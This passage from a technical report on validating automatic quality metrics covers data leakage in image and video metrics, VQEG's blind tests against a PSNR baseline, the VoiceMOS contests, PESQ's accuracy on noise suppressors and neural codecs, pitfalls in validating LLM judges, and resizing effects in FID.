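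DeepBIQ, one of the four, was trained in two stages. Its developers first took a neural network already trained to recognise objects and trained it further to sort images into five quality classes. They then trained a second program to predict the average human rating from the network's internal measurements. Test images held out of only the second stage are not unseen if the network learned from them and their ratings in the first.

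DeepBIQ's code was not public, so Götz-Hahn and colleagues trained their own version with and without the leak. On a collection of ordinary photographs, it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the leak, close to the published 0.89, and 0.76 without it.

Another leak came from dividing images at random. The KADID-10k dataset contains 81 photographs, each with 125 distorted copies (25 kinds of distortion at five levels). If 80% of the copies are randomly assigned to training, the training set will contain about 100 copies of each photograph. The network will then be tested on photographs it was trained on, often with slightly more or less of the same distortion. To prevent this, all copies of a photograph must go into the same part of the data.

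Removing the leaks had these effects on the Spearman correlations:

| Metric | Test collection | Published | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBIQ | LIVE-in-the-wild (ordinary photographs) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| DeepBIQ | TID2013 (damaged copies) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| MultiGAP-NRIQA | KADID-10k (damaged copies) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| CNN-SVR | KoNViD-1k (video) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| CNN-LSTM | KoNViD-1k (video) | 0.85 | 0.63 |

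A simple baseline would have raised doubts about the two video metrics. Their developers reported that the network put more than 95% of frames in the right quality class, but the training data and the data for this check included frames from the same videos. When Götz-Hahn and colleagues trained the network correctly, it was right for 47% of test videos, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common class.

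The score for an older metric, HOSA, was another warning sign. HOSA's developers had reported a correlation of 0.73 on TID2013, but the MultiGAP-NRIQA paper reported 0.95. A leak can raise the scores of all the trained metrics in a comparison, so the new metric's lead may still look believable. Checking whether a known metric gets its usual score can reveal the leak.

Götz-Hahn and colleagues could not explain the results of the fifth metric, DeepRN, even after adding a leak on purpose. Saupe was a co-author of the original DeepRN paper, and the failure to reproduce its results had prompted the investigation.

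False results also harm other researchers. The best earlier metric had reached 0.78 on KoNViD-1k, so a new one that reached 0.80 in a valid test would have been an advance. But it would have looked like a failure next to a published 0.85, and Götz-Hahn and colleagues warn that journals are likely to reject such work.

Pinson, Corriveau and colleagues reserve 10% of each collection in their shared software for a final check, to limit exaggerated claims. They note that this works only if the reserved items share few scenes and processing systems with the rest. The check also relies on developers not looking at the reserved data, which they can download.

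### The first test by the Video Quality Experts Group

VQEG had used a stricter test in the 1990s, in which developers submitted their metrics before seeing the test clips. *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) describes the test in detail. The group formed in October 1997 to advise ITU on which video metrics to standardise. In May 1998 it agreed a plan for the viewing sessions and the analysis, and by August ten organisations had submitted metrics, which VQEG calls models.

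Independent laboratories chose the 20 source clips, which included a rugby match, scrolling text and a nearly motionless sailboat. VQEG's members chose 16 processing systems, ranging from heavy compression for video calls to broadcast equipment. The laboratories then set the exact parameters in secret so that developers could not tune their models to them.

Eight laboratories collected 26,715 votes from 297 viewers with the DSCQS method, in which people rate both the original clip and the processed copy. The developers ran their own models on the clips, and independent laboratories repeated the calculation for 32 randomly chosen clips. The two sets of scores had to match to within 0.1%.

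The rules also prevented developers from choosing convenient clips. A German institute ran its model only on the kinds of damage the model was designed for, and VQEG excluded the results, leaving nine models. However, testers and developers were not fully separate, because the Japanese broadcaster NHK ran viewing sessions and had also co-submitted a model. Another VQEG test plan bars any organisation that submits a model, or has a conflict of interest, from acting as an independent laboratory.

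VQEG added PSNR, the simple measure of pixel error, to the test as a baseline in September 1999, more than a year after the developers had submitted their models. Depending on the measure of agreement, seven or eight of the nine models were statistically indistinguishable from one another and from PSNR. VQEG recommended none of the models to ITU and concluded that none could replace human viewers.

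Without PSNR in the comparison, the result would have looked like a tie between several good models. Including it showed that, at least in this test, years of work on imitating human vision had produced no measurable improvement over a simple calculation from the pixel differences between two pictures.

VQEG suggested three reasons why PSNR did so well:

- **Variety:** Smaller studies had found some models significantly better than PSNR, perhaps because they contained the kinds of damage for which those models had been designed. The new test covered many more.
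- **Alignment:** PSNR does badly if the copy is slightly shifted, but the organisers had lined up every copy with its original.
- **Viewing conditions:** Everyone watched from the same distance on a similar set-up. Some models can adjust for distance and screen size, but PSNR cannot.

VQEG's later summary, *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)*, attributes the failure to separate the models to the test, whose processing systems covered too narrow a range of quality. This seems to contradict the original report, which calls the range extremely large. The two accounts probably differ because the organisers split the systems into a high-quality and a low-quality test and analysed them separately. Each half had a narrower range, which lowers correlations and makes differences between models harder to detect.

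Several developers replied that they already had better versions of their models. KPN and Swisscom, for example, had trained their model almost entirely on European-format video and had not expected it to do so much worse on the American format. They reported that simple retraining fixed this, but they retrained it on the test data, so the improvement was not measured on unseen data. In its summary, VQEG warns readers not to compare models trained on these clips with models submitted before the clips were known.

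### Four models reach the standard

VQEG ran a second test from 2001 to 2003 and changed the parts of the first that had gone wrong. Each television format now had one test with a wide range of quality, and models had to align the copy with the original themselves, as they would in practice. VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) covers the six models that completed the test, with 64 processed clips in each format and 93 viewers in total. Developers supplied some of the source clips, but independent laboratories chose which clips to pair with which processing systems, and developers received these combinations only after submitting their models.

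These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings, after fitting:

| Model | American format (525 lines) | European format (625 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA (US government) | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 0.779 |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| CPqD (Brazil) | 0.835 | 0.898 |
| **PSNR** | **0.804** | **0.733** |
| NASA | 0.759 | 0.884 |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 0.703 |

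The best models were now significantly better than PSNR in both formats. On pairs of clips in the American format, NTIA's model was wrong at least 18% of the time and PSNR at least 32%. ITU judged four models accurate enough to standardise, according to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*, and published the standards in 2004.

The table also shows the danger of relying on one test. British Telecom's model nearly matched the best in the American format but ranked fifth of the six in the European one. NASA's model scored below PSNR in the American format but close to the top in the European one.

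Even a baseline as simple as PSNR needs a precise definition. British Telecom, NTIA and Yonsei University each calculated it for the same American-format clips, with different alignment methods. Before fitting, the correlations with human ratings were 0.61, 0.70 and 0.79. A developer could therefore make a new metric look better by comparing it with a poor version of PSNR. According to VQEG's *Reduced Reference and No Reference Television (RRNR-TV)*, ITU later standardised the version that VQEG used as the minimum for other models to beat.

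### Why no-reference models kept dropping out

No-reference models did not have this success. VQEG accepted them as entries in five rounds of testing, including those described in its *Multimedia Phase I* and *High Definition Television (HDTV)*. Some rounds also tested reduced-reference models, which compare the copy with a few measurements of the original.

| Test | Final report | Models that ITU considered accurate enough | No-reference models |
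|---|---|---|---|
| Television, first phase | 2000 | None | All withdrawn |
| Television, second phase | 2003 | Four full-reference | All withdrawn |
| Multimedia | 2008 | Some full-reference and reduced-reference | Tested, but not accurate enough |
| Television without the full original | 2009 | Some reduced-reference | All withdrawn |
| High-definition television | 2010 | One full-reference, one reduced-reference | All withdrawn |

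VQEG's summaries don't include the reasons for the withdrawals, but the one group of models that was not withdrawn did poorly. Withdrawing lets a developer avoid publishing a bad result, but it leaves readers with only the developer's own figures. Pinson's review provided some independent results by testing published metrics without needing their developers to take part.

### VoiceMOS and AudioMOS

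Speech researchers now run blind tests as regular contests. The VoiceMOS Challenge began in 2022 and, for 2025 only, became the AudioMOS Challenge and included music and other sounds. Teams develop programs that predict listeners' average ratings. The organisers then release recordings without ratings, and the teams usually have about a week to submit predictions. Each contest includes baseline programs that anyone can download.

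*Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) reviews the first four contests. In 2022, the training and test ratings came from the same listening test, and the best team's ranking of speech systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 with the listeners' ranking. The best baseline reached 0.921, so the team's new work added only 0.018.

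The organisers made the next contest harder by asking for predictions while the listening tests were still under way, so nobody knew the right answers. No single program did well on all three kinds of audio, which were French synthetic speech, converted singing and noisy Chinese speech. In 2024 the teams had to rank only the best quarter of the 2022 systems, which listeners had rated again, and they did much worse than on the full range.

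*The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 24 teams. In the music contest, all the teams beat the baseline and the best correlations exceeded 0.95. But the organisers divided the clips at random, so the same music generators appeared in both the training and test data. Huang considers this set-up too easy. The result shows that the programs can rate new clips from familiar generators, which is much less useful to someone who has just built a new generator.

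The latest contest returned to speech. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, describe 18 teams and three groups of tasks. These are the best Spearman correlations that they report:

| Task | Best correlation |
|---|---|
| Rate recordings after noise removal | 0.779 |
| Compare two such recordings | 0.487 |
| Rate the naturalness of emotional synthetic speech | 0.758 |
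| Rate how well that speech expresses the intended emotion | 0.785 |

These figures are for single recordings or pairs, while the earlier ones were for whole systems, so they don't show that the programs have become worse. The low figure for comparisons matters most to developers, who usually want to know which of two versions is better. The programs chose the right version more often when listeners heard a larger difference between the two.

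The noise-removal task used new recordings, but all six noise-removal systems were also in the development data. One of the two leading teams used the ratings of that data to decide how to combine 29 scores, so the contest did not test how well this combination would work for a system outside those six. A third group of tasks, on whether a synthetic voice matches a speaker and accent, did include systems absent from the training data. Most teams beat both baselines there too.

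As one baseline, the organisers used an LLM judge, giving Gemini 3 Flash the same instructions as the human listeners and asking it to rate the emotion in each recording. Most teams did better, which suggests that anyone with thousands of human ratings should try training a specialised program before relying on a prompted judge. The result is not a fair comparison of the underlying models, because the teams had access to more than 12,000 rated recordings and Gemini received no training on them.

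### Unseen data for LLM judges

LLM judges can benefit from all the leaks described above. SummEval, for example, has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. If a developer trains a judge on a random 80% of the summaries, the training data will include about 13 summaries of each article. Because the crowdworkers' scores depended partly on the source article, the judge could improve its test results by learning which articles tend to get high ratings. Putting all summaries of an article in either the training set or the test set would prevent this.

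A judge with no special training can still be overfitted to the test data if a developer uses that data to choose its prompt. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 labelled answers, and each prompt has a long-run accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% by luck. Real prompts tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the developer still needs new labelled answers to measure the chosen prompt's accuracy.

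With a public benchmark, unlike in VQEG's tests, the company that trained the judge model may have included the questions and human labels in the training data, and outsiders usually cannot check. The best protection is to follow VQEG's order of events and fix the model version, prompt and threshold before collecting new answers and human labels. If the judge does much worse on these than on the public benchmark, contamination may be the cause, but the new answers may also be harder to judge.

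### Answer length as a baseline

For judges that compare two answers, the closest equivalent of PSNR is a rule that always chooses the longer one. The rule requires no understanding of either answer, so barely beating it is very little evidence that a judge can assess quality.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer the longer one in 65. Two judges each agree with them 75% of the time:

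| | Correct when people prefer the longer answer (65 pairs) | Correct when people prefer the shorter answer (35 pairs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 65 | 0 | 65% |
| Judge A | 63 | 12 | 75% |
| Judge B | 49 | 26 | 75% |

Judge A chooses the longer answer in 86 of the 100 pairs. When the shorter answer is better, Judge A is right only 34% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Judge B is about equally accurate whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so testers should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs, along with the length rule's score.

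Norman and colleagues found a negligible length preference in recent judges, but that doesn't show how well the length rule would do on the same benchmarks. People may prefer longer answers for good reasons, such as completeness. If they usually do, the length rule will often agree with them too, and even an unbiased judge's agreement rate will look more impressive than it is.

Testers should also say whether they count words, characters or tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), because the choice could change the baseline, as alignment did for PSNR. Other simple rules can expose faults in the data. For example, a rule that always chooses the first answer would score 100% on RewardBench if the tester forgot to randomise the order of the answers.

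### Whether independent testing is too slow

VQEG published its first report 19 months after receiving the models and acknowledged that many of the developers had since built new ones. LLM judges change faster than video metrics did, so by the time a similar test of them was published, few people would probably still use the models it covered.

Most of that delay is avoidable. The 2026 VoiceMOS organisers released the test recordings on 31 July, closed submissions on 10 August and announced the results on 31 August. The whole contest took less than four months, partly because the recordings for the noise-removal task came from another contest. Collecting human ratings from scratch would have taken longer.

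Human labels can also be reused when the judge changes. A company could keep 500 labelled answers secret and run each new version of its judge on them. At the earlier price of $0.017 per item for a GPT-6-astra judge, each run would cost $8.50. The people who write the judge's prompts should not see the answers or receive detailed results after every attempt, or they will gradually fit the judge to the test. Regularly replacing some of the answers would limit this and keep the set closer to what current AI systems produce.

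The objection is stronger for a new task with no human labels. A team that needs results this week cannot wait for a contest, but it can ask colleagues who did not build the judge to label a small random sample. This estimates the judge's accuracy less precisely than a large independent test would, so the team should make weaker claims.

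## Checking a score on new kinds of system: PESQ and speech

Even a well-run blind test covers only the systems that existed at the time, but developers may use the metric for decades while the technology changes. Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) is the best-documented case. The ITU standardised it as P.862 in 2001 for telephone networks, and researchers now use it to evaluate noise removal and speech generated by neural networks.

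### How PESQ calculates a score

PESQ compares a clean recording with the version that comes out of a telephone system. It works in six steps:

1. **Level alignment:** The program scales both recordings to the same level and filters them to imitate a telephone handset.
2. **Time alignment:** On an internet call, the delay can change partway through. The program estimates the delay for each stretch of speech, and splits the stretch if the delay changes within it.
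3. **Auditory transform:** It cuts both recordings into overlapping frames of 32 milliseconds and measures the energy in frequency bands that resemble those of human hearing. It partly compensates for steady differences in tone and volume, then converts energy into perceived loudness.
4. **Disturbance:** It subtracts the original's loudness from the copy's in every band and frame, and ignores differences too small to hear. One measure treats added and missing sound alike. Another counts mainly added sound, which annoys listeners more.
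5. **Averaging:** It combines each measure over the whole recording, with extra weight for short bursts of severe damage.
6. **Score:** It subtracts both results from 4.5.

If D is the general disturbance and A is the disturbance from added sound, the raw score is:

raw score = 4.5 − 0.1 × D − 0.0309 × A

In 2003 ITU added a formula that converts this to the scale of a listening test:

predicted MOS = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + e^(4.6607 − 1.4945 × raw score))

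For example, a recording with D = 10 and A = 20 has a raw score of 2.88 and a predicted MOS of 2.65. An undamaged copy gets 4.5 and 4.55.

### The conditions it was built for

PESQ's developers reported an average correlation of 0.935 with listeners' ratings in 22 tests they had used during development. The average was also 0.935 in eight tests they had not seen, so the agreement did not come simply from fitting the program to familiar data. Both correlations were calculated from average scores for whole network conditions, after fitting a curve.

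The standard separates the conditions that these tests covered from those that they did not:

| Status in 2001 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tested, with acceptable accuracy | Transmission errors, changing delay, noise around the speaker, most mobile-phone compression at 4 kilobits per second or more |
| Not yet tested | Noise reduction, echo cancellers, music, several people talking at once, the same kinds of compression below 4 kilobits per second |
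| Inaccurate or not intended | Calls that are too quiet, echo of the speaker's own voice, delays that disrupt a conversation |

Some of the exclusions follow directly from PESQ's method. PESQ equalises the levels at the start and removes delay, so its score cannot reflect whether a call is too quiet or how much the delay will annoy two people in conversation.

Aalto University's *Objective quality evaluation* also warns that PESQ can give unreliable scores for "musical noise", short random tones that come and go. Programs that alter a recording's frequency spectrum, as many noise suppressors do, can leave this noise behind.

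### Noise suppression

A noise suppressor usually damages the speech somewhat while it removes background noise. In *Evaluation of Objective Quality Measures for Speech Enhancement*, Hu and Loizou (2008) tested whether PESQ and other metrics could predict listeners' ratings of the processed audio. They used four classes of suppression algorithm, four types of real-world noise and two noise levels. Listeners rated the speech, the background and the overall quality separately, following the ITU's P.835 method.

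PESQ did better than the other established metrics. Its correlation with overall quality was 0.89 when Hu and Loizou averaged the results over many recordings. That is lower than its correlation for telephone networks, but PESQ is still useful for comparing algorithms.

Lin, Zhou and Qiu (2019), in *A Composite Objective Measure on Subjective Evaluation of Speech Enhancement Algorithms*, reproduce lower figures from a textbook by Loizou, based on 43,008 ratings. PESQ's correlation with the ratings was 0.65 for overall quality, 0.57 for damage to the speech and 0.48 for the background. These figures are probably lower because they describe single recordings. They also show a limit of any single score. A much simpler measure of differences in the spectrum reached 0.66 for damage to the speech, so a developer who wants to know which part of the problem remains would learn little from PESQ.

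Newer suppressors use neural networks. Microsoft's developers of DNSMOS, the no-reference metric that ranked two noise-removal networks correctly in an earlier section, built it for this task. In *DNSMOS* (2020), they averaged scores and human ratings for each suppressor and found these Pearson correlations:

| Metric | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 0.93 |
| POLQA | 0.79 |
| PESQ | 0.78 |
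| Signal-to-distortion ratio | 0.23 |

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain PESQ's result. When DNSMOS's developers repeated a listening test, the average ratings from the two runs had a correlation above 0.9. For single clips the correlation was only about 0.5, so no metric could have predicted those ratings well. The comparison does favour DNSMOS, because its developers ran the comparison on the kind of system they had designed DNSMOS for.

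PESQ measures how similar a recording is to a reference recording, so it can reward a recording for having the same noise as its reference. This is one weakness of using PESQ to test noise removal. When Manocha and colleagues added noise in a limited band of frequencies to a clean reference, the test recording's score rose by up to 0.1. When they added the same noise to both recordings, the score rose by up to 0.2, even though the test recording was now noisier.

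### Neural codecs

A codec is a program that compresses a recording and reconstructs it. In a neural codec, a trained network does the reconstruction. Like the speech generator that POLQA marked down in the report's opening example, a neural codec can produce speech that sounds good but has a different waveform from the original.

Two studies from 2025 tested existing metrics on such codecs. In *Assessing Speech Quality Metrics for Evaluation of Neural Audio Codecs*, Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues (2025) compared 45 metrics with crowdsourced ratings. They processed 100 clean speech recordings under 17 conditions, each a codec at a particular data rate between about 1 and 8 kilobits per second. Listeners heard one processed version at a time, along with the original and an anchor, and rated it from 0 to 100. Each file received about seven ratings.

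*Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) reports a smaller listening test that used the standard MUSHRA method. The test covered four codecs and two vocoders, which are programs that turn a codec's compressed data back into sound. Eleven recordings contained only speech, and another 11 combined speech with background audio. After screening, 11 listeners remained for the speech-only recordings and 17 for the combined ones.

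These are the Pearson correlations for single recordings, ignoring the minus sign for metrics that give better recordings lower scores:

| Metric | Mack: clean speech | Lanzendörfer: clean speech | Lanzendörfer: speech with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ, with a reference | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| PESQ | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| WARP-Q | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

PESQ did surprisingly well compared with SCOREQ, a recent metric that uses a neural network, and WARP-Q, a conventional metric designed for codecs that generate speech. With background audio, PESQ had the highest correlation of all the metrics that Lanzendörfer and Grötschla tested.

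The gap between 0.73 and 0.89 may come from the choice of systems. One of Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's vocoders, Multi-Band Diffusion, performed much worse than they expected, probably because of audible artefacts. Its average PESQ score for clean speech was 1.82, while the other five systems scored from 2.56 to 3.90. One clearly bad system widens the range of quality, which raises the correlation.

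The smaller study also cannot show which metric is best. Its clean-speech test included only 66 combinations of system and recording. The difference between 0.89 for PESQ and 0.94 for SCOREQ could be due to chance, according to the significance formula from the section on measuring agreement.

Mack and colleagues found that some codecs had almost the same average PESQ score even though listeners' ratings of them differed by about 35 points out of 100. PESQ's overall correlation hides this problem. Averaging the 100 recordings for each condition raised PESQ's correlation only from 0.73 to 0.79, while SCOREQ's rose from 0.87 to 0.95. PESQ's errors are therefore largely specific to the codec, and more recordings would not fix them.

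### When every good system gets the same score

Several of the best no-reference metrics had a different fault. UTMOS reached a correlation of 0.82 in the study by Mack and colleagues, but its scores were nearly constant for the codecs that listeners rated highest. The no-reference version of SCOREQ and two other leading metrics also levelled off. PESQ, WARP-Q and the full-reference version of SCOREQ kept a nearly linear relationship with listeners' ratings.

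Mack and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the training data. Developers train many no-reference metrics to predict ratings that listeners gave on a five-point scale without hearing the original. If listeners give a 5 to every recording that sounds good, the ratings contain little information about which of those recordings is better. In their own test, Mack and colleagues used a 100-point scale and let listeners compare each version with the original.

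Another possible explanation is that listeners who hear the original mark down harmless differences, such as a slightly altered voice, that they would never notice without it. In that case, the no-reference metrics would correctly rate the best codecs as equal. The choice between scoring with and without the original depends on whether the codec should preserve a particular recording or just produce speech that sounds good.

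Mack and colleagues recommend UTMOS, SCOREQ and two other no-reference metrics for codecs of low to medium quality. For high-quality codecs, they recommend metrics that compare the output with the original audio. So a metric can suit a codec early in a project and become unsuitable as the codec improves, even if the metric and the kind of system stay the same.

DNSMOS failed more obviously. Its correlation in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's study was 0.68 for clean speech and −0.07 for speech with background audio. On the combined audio, it scored the disappointing Multi-Band Diffusion higher on average (2.75) than DAC (2.66), the codec that listeners preferred. DNSMOS is a metric for noise suppressors, so low scores are understandable if it treats wanted background sound as noise, but that makes it useless for film soundtracks.

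### Clean speech with the wrong sounds

Older noise suppressors filter a recording, so their mistakes are leftover noise and damaged speech. A generative system instead produces a new, clean recording that should contain the same words. *Evaluation Metrics for Generative Speech Enhancement Methods* (Pirklbauer, Sach and colleagues, 2023) describes two errors this makes possible: mumbled speech and substituted phonemes (the individual sounds that make up words).

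Suppose someone says "Take fifteen milligrams" in a noisy room, and the system outputs a clear "Take fifty milligrams". A no-reference metric such as DNSMOS may still give the output an excellent score, because it sounds good and the metric has no access to the original words.

PESQ compares a recording's loudness patterns with those of the original, not their words. A wrong sound may last only a fraction of a second, while harmless changes in voice or timing can affect the whole recording. A correct sentence in a slightly different voice could therefore score lower than one with a dangerous mistake. Pirklbauer and colleagues regard metrics of this kind as unreliable for generative systems because they depend on how closely the output sounds like the original.

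Listeners can make the same mistake as the no-reference metrics. In an ordinary five-point test, they don't hear the original either, so they have no reason to lower their ratings for "fifty". A metric could match those ratings perfectly and still miss the error. To validate a metric for this use, researchers would need to give listeners the original or ask them to write down the words they hear.

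Pirklbauer and colleagues propose an additional measure, the Levenshtein phoneme distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of phonemes into another. "Ship" and "chip" each have three phonemes and differ only in the first, so their distance is 1. The measure does not reflect how pleasant the voice is, so it can supplement a quality score but not replace it.

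They still recommend the older metrics, using PESQ when the input noise is strong, and DNSMOS and the similar NISQA when it is moderate or weak. This makes sense if strong noise causes a generative system to invent more of the speech, because only a comparison with the original can reveal those changes.

### One name, several metrics

"PESQ" can refer to at least four calculations. Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, compared them on the same audio:

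- the raw telephone score from 2001;
- the same score after conversion to the MOS scale;
- a wideband version for a larger range of frequencies, from 2005;
- the wideband version with a correction that ITU published in 2018.

Raw PESQ scores and uncorrected wideband scores for the same recording differed by as much as 1.86 points, with an RMSE of 0.58. If a paper reports a PESQ of 3.0 without naming the version, its speech could therefore be better or worse than speech with the same score in another paper.

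ITU's *P.862 (2001) Cor.2* corrects an error that had stood for more than a decade. It reports that the wideband version of PESQ passed sound to its loudness model at the wrong level, which exaggerated damage and made predictions 0.8 points too low on average. On the recordings that Torcoli and colleagues used, the correction changed scores by up to 1.30 points.

Most researchers still use the uncorrected version. ITU described the change in a document but left users to edit the program themselves, and no public program included it until Torcoli and colleagues released one. The correction barely affects PESQ's correlation with listeners' ratings. Someone who scores two systems with the same version will usually reach the same conclusion whichever version they use, but someone who requires a score above 3 may not.

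Torcoli and colleagues also found that ITU's own PESQ program mishandles stereo files. PESQ is designed for single-channel audio, but when given a stereo file, the program alternates samples from the left and right channels and treats them as one long recording. The resulting scores look plausible enough that a user would not notice the mistake from them alone, and in two tests they correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.73 and 0.83.

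The ITU deleted the standard *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) on 5 January 2024 and now refers users to POLQA. (Torcoli and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2018, the year of the last correction.) PESQ remains far more popular, mainly because it has many free programs, unlike POLQA. Torcoli and colleagues searched Google Scholar for 2024 and found more than 4,600 results for PESQ and just over 100 for POLQA. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla left POLQA out of their study partly because they had no access to it.

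POLQA, PESQ's official successor, covers a wider range of frequencies, up to 20,000 hertz according to ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction*, and Aalto University considers it more reliable for most practical purposes. But it was hardly better than PESQ in the DNSMOS developers' test, and it produced the false ranking in this report's opening example, so it also needs testing on new systems.

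### What a validation result covers

A validation result applies to one exact version of a score, one class of systems and one range of quality. If any of them changes, the old result is only a reason to think that the score might work. PESQ's record shows how hard the outcome is to guess:

| Systems | What the researchers compared | PESQ's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone networks | Averages for network conditions | 0.94 |
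| Noise suppression algorithms, 2008 | Averages over many recordings | 0.89 |
| Noise suppressors, 2020 | Averages for each suppressor | 0.78 |
| 17 neural codec conditions | Single recordings | 0.73 |
| Six neural codecs and vocoders, clean speech | Single recordings | 0.89 |
| The same six, with background audio | Single recordings | 0.90 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tests differ in their range of quality and in how much they average. Still, PESQ remained useful for some neural codecs, while DNSMOS, which is almost 20 years newer, failed on a type of audio outside its intended use, so an old metric does not necessarily fail on new technology. A metric's accuracy is unknown outside its tested range, and the only way to measure it there is to collect new ratings.

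Such a test can be small. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test of combined audio had 17 listeners rate nine versions of 11 recordings, and those fewer than 1,700 ratings were enough to reveal the problem with DNSMOS. The test should include the new kind of system alongside familiar ones, and the analyst should plot each system's average score against its average rating. A system far from the others on the plot is a warning sign, even if the overall correlation is high.

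### LLM judges and newer models

The same problem affects LLM judges, because the human labels used to test them are often for the output of old models. The answers in MT-Bench came from six chatbots, none newer than spring 2023. SummEval's summaries came from systems built in 2020 or earlier. When Norman and colleagues tested judges from April 2026 on MT-Bench, they measured how well those judges agree with people about answers from much older chatbots.

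JudgeBench shows how poorly an automated judge can do when the task changes. It uses pairs of answers to difficult questions, one correct and one wrong. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so their style gives a judge little help. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, GPT-4o was barely better than guessing at judging these pairs. Its predecessor, GPT-4, had reached high agreement with people on MT-Bench, but that agreement was a poor guide to whether such a judge could find a mistake in a hard problem.

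Judges have since improved a great deal, and the best one Norman and colleagues tested was almost always right. But the wrong answers in those pairs are the kind a 2024 model makes. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to find.

The effect can be large even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose a judge flags 95% of obvious errors, 40% of subtle ones and 5% of correct answers. A developer tests it on 1,000 answers from an older model, then uses it on 1,000 answers from a newer one:

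| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 300 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 80 |
| Errors that the judge flags | 325 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 51% |
| Correct answers that it flags | 30 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 53% |

The judge flags 9.6% of the newer model's answers. If the developer corrects this figure using the Rogan–Gladen formula and the sensitivity from the older model, the estimated error rate is 6%, while the true rate is 10%.

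Fiedler's biology test, described in the section on error rates, shows that a judge's accuracy can differ this much between real models. There too, the judge did worse on answers from the more accurate model, Gemma. The test covered only two small models, so we can't tell whether Gemma's mistakes were subtler or whether the judge was affected by something else, such as Gemma's style.

Judges' scores may also level off at high quality, as those of the no-reference speech metrics did. If a rubric's top grade requires only a correct and clearly written answer, most answers from two strong models will receive it. Similar averages would then be weak evidence that the models are equally good. Comparing their answers directly, with human labels for a sample, would be a better test.

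Upgrading the judge whenever the models improve can help, as the results on JudgeBench suggest, but each new judge needs its own validation, much as each version of PESQ does. Upgrading also may not be enough for the strongest models, since no stronger judge is available to grade them.

A judge can sometimes grade a model more capable than itself. Checking an answer against a reliable solution is easier than solving the problem, which is why GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it had a reference. For computer code, the judge can run tests. If neither a reference nor tests are available, a developer should have qualified people label a sample of the new model's answers and compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that sample with the earlier figures before using the judge to claim progress.

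## Checking each component of a score: Fréchet Inception Distance

Testing a metric on a new kind of system can show that the metric fails without showing which part to replace. Researchers have separately tested each part of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most widely used score for image generators, and proposed a repair for each.

### How FID works

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, usually 50,000 of each:

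1. **Preprocessing:** The program resizes every image to 299 × 299 pixels.
2. **Features:** It passes each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. It records 2,048 numbers, or features, from the layer just before the network picks a category.
3. **Summary:** For each set, it calculates the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair.
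4. **Distance:** It treats both sets of features as normal distributions (bell curves in 2,048 dimensions) and measures the distance between them.

If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the means and covariances of the real images, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the generated ones, then:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among real images, and 0.5 and 1.2 among generated ones, the distance is (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.2)² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

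Another generator produces images whose feature is −1 in half of them and +1 in the other half. The feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as it does for the real images, so the distance is 0. This is a perfect score, even though the feature varies smoothly across the real images instead of taking only two values.

FID can therefore go wrong in its preprocessing, its feature network, its assumption that image features are normally distributed, or its estimate of their means and covariances from a limited number of images.

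### Resizing and compression

A program that shrinks an image has to discard detail, and it should average neighbouring pixels first. In a row of alternating black and white pixels with values of 0, 255, 0, 255, averaging each pair gives an even grey, but keeping only the first pixel of each pair gives solid black.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, 2021) found a milder form of this mistake in two popular FID programs, one based on TensorFlow and the other on PyTorch. Both averaged over a small fixed area no matter how much they shrank the image. This left jagged patterns in hair and glasses, and the two programs also produced different features from the same photograph.

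Compression can also distort the score. Many collections of real images are stored as JPEGs, and image generators don't fully reproduce the faint damage from JPEG compression. A developer can therefore get a much better FID by saving the generated images as JPEGs, although this makes them slightly worse. Parmar and colleagues released a standard program, Clean-FID, so that researchers would at least all use the same preprocessing.

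In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) changed only the method used to shrink real face photographs, and one generator's FID rose by 1.0. That increase is large enough to matter, because good face generators can have an FID of about 5.

### A network trained on the wrong categories

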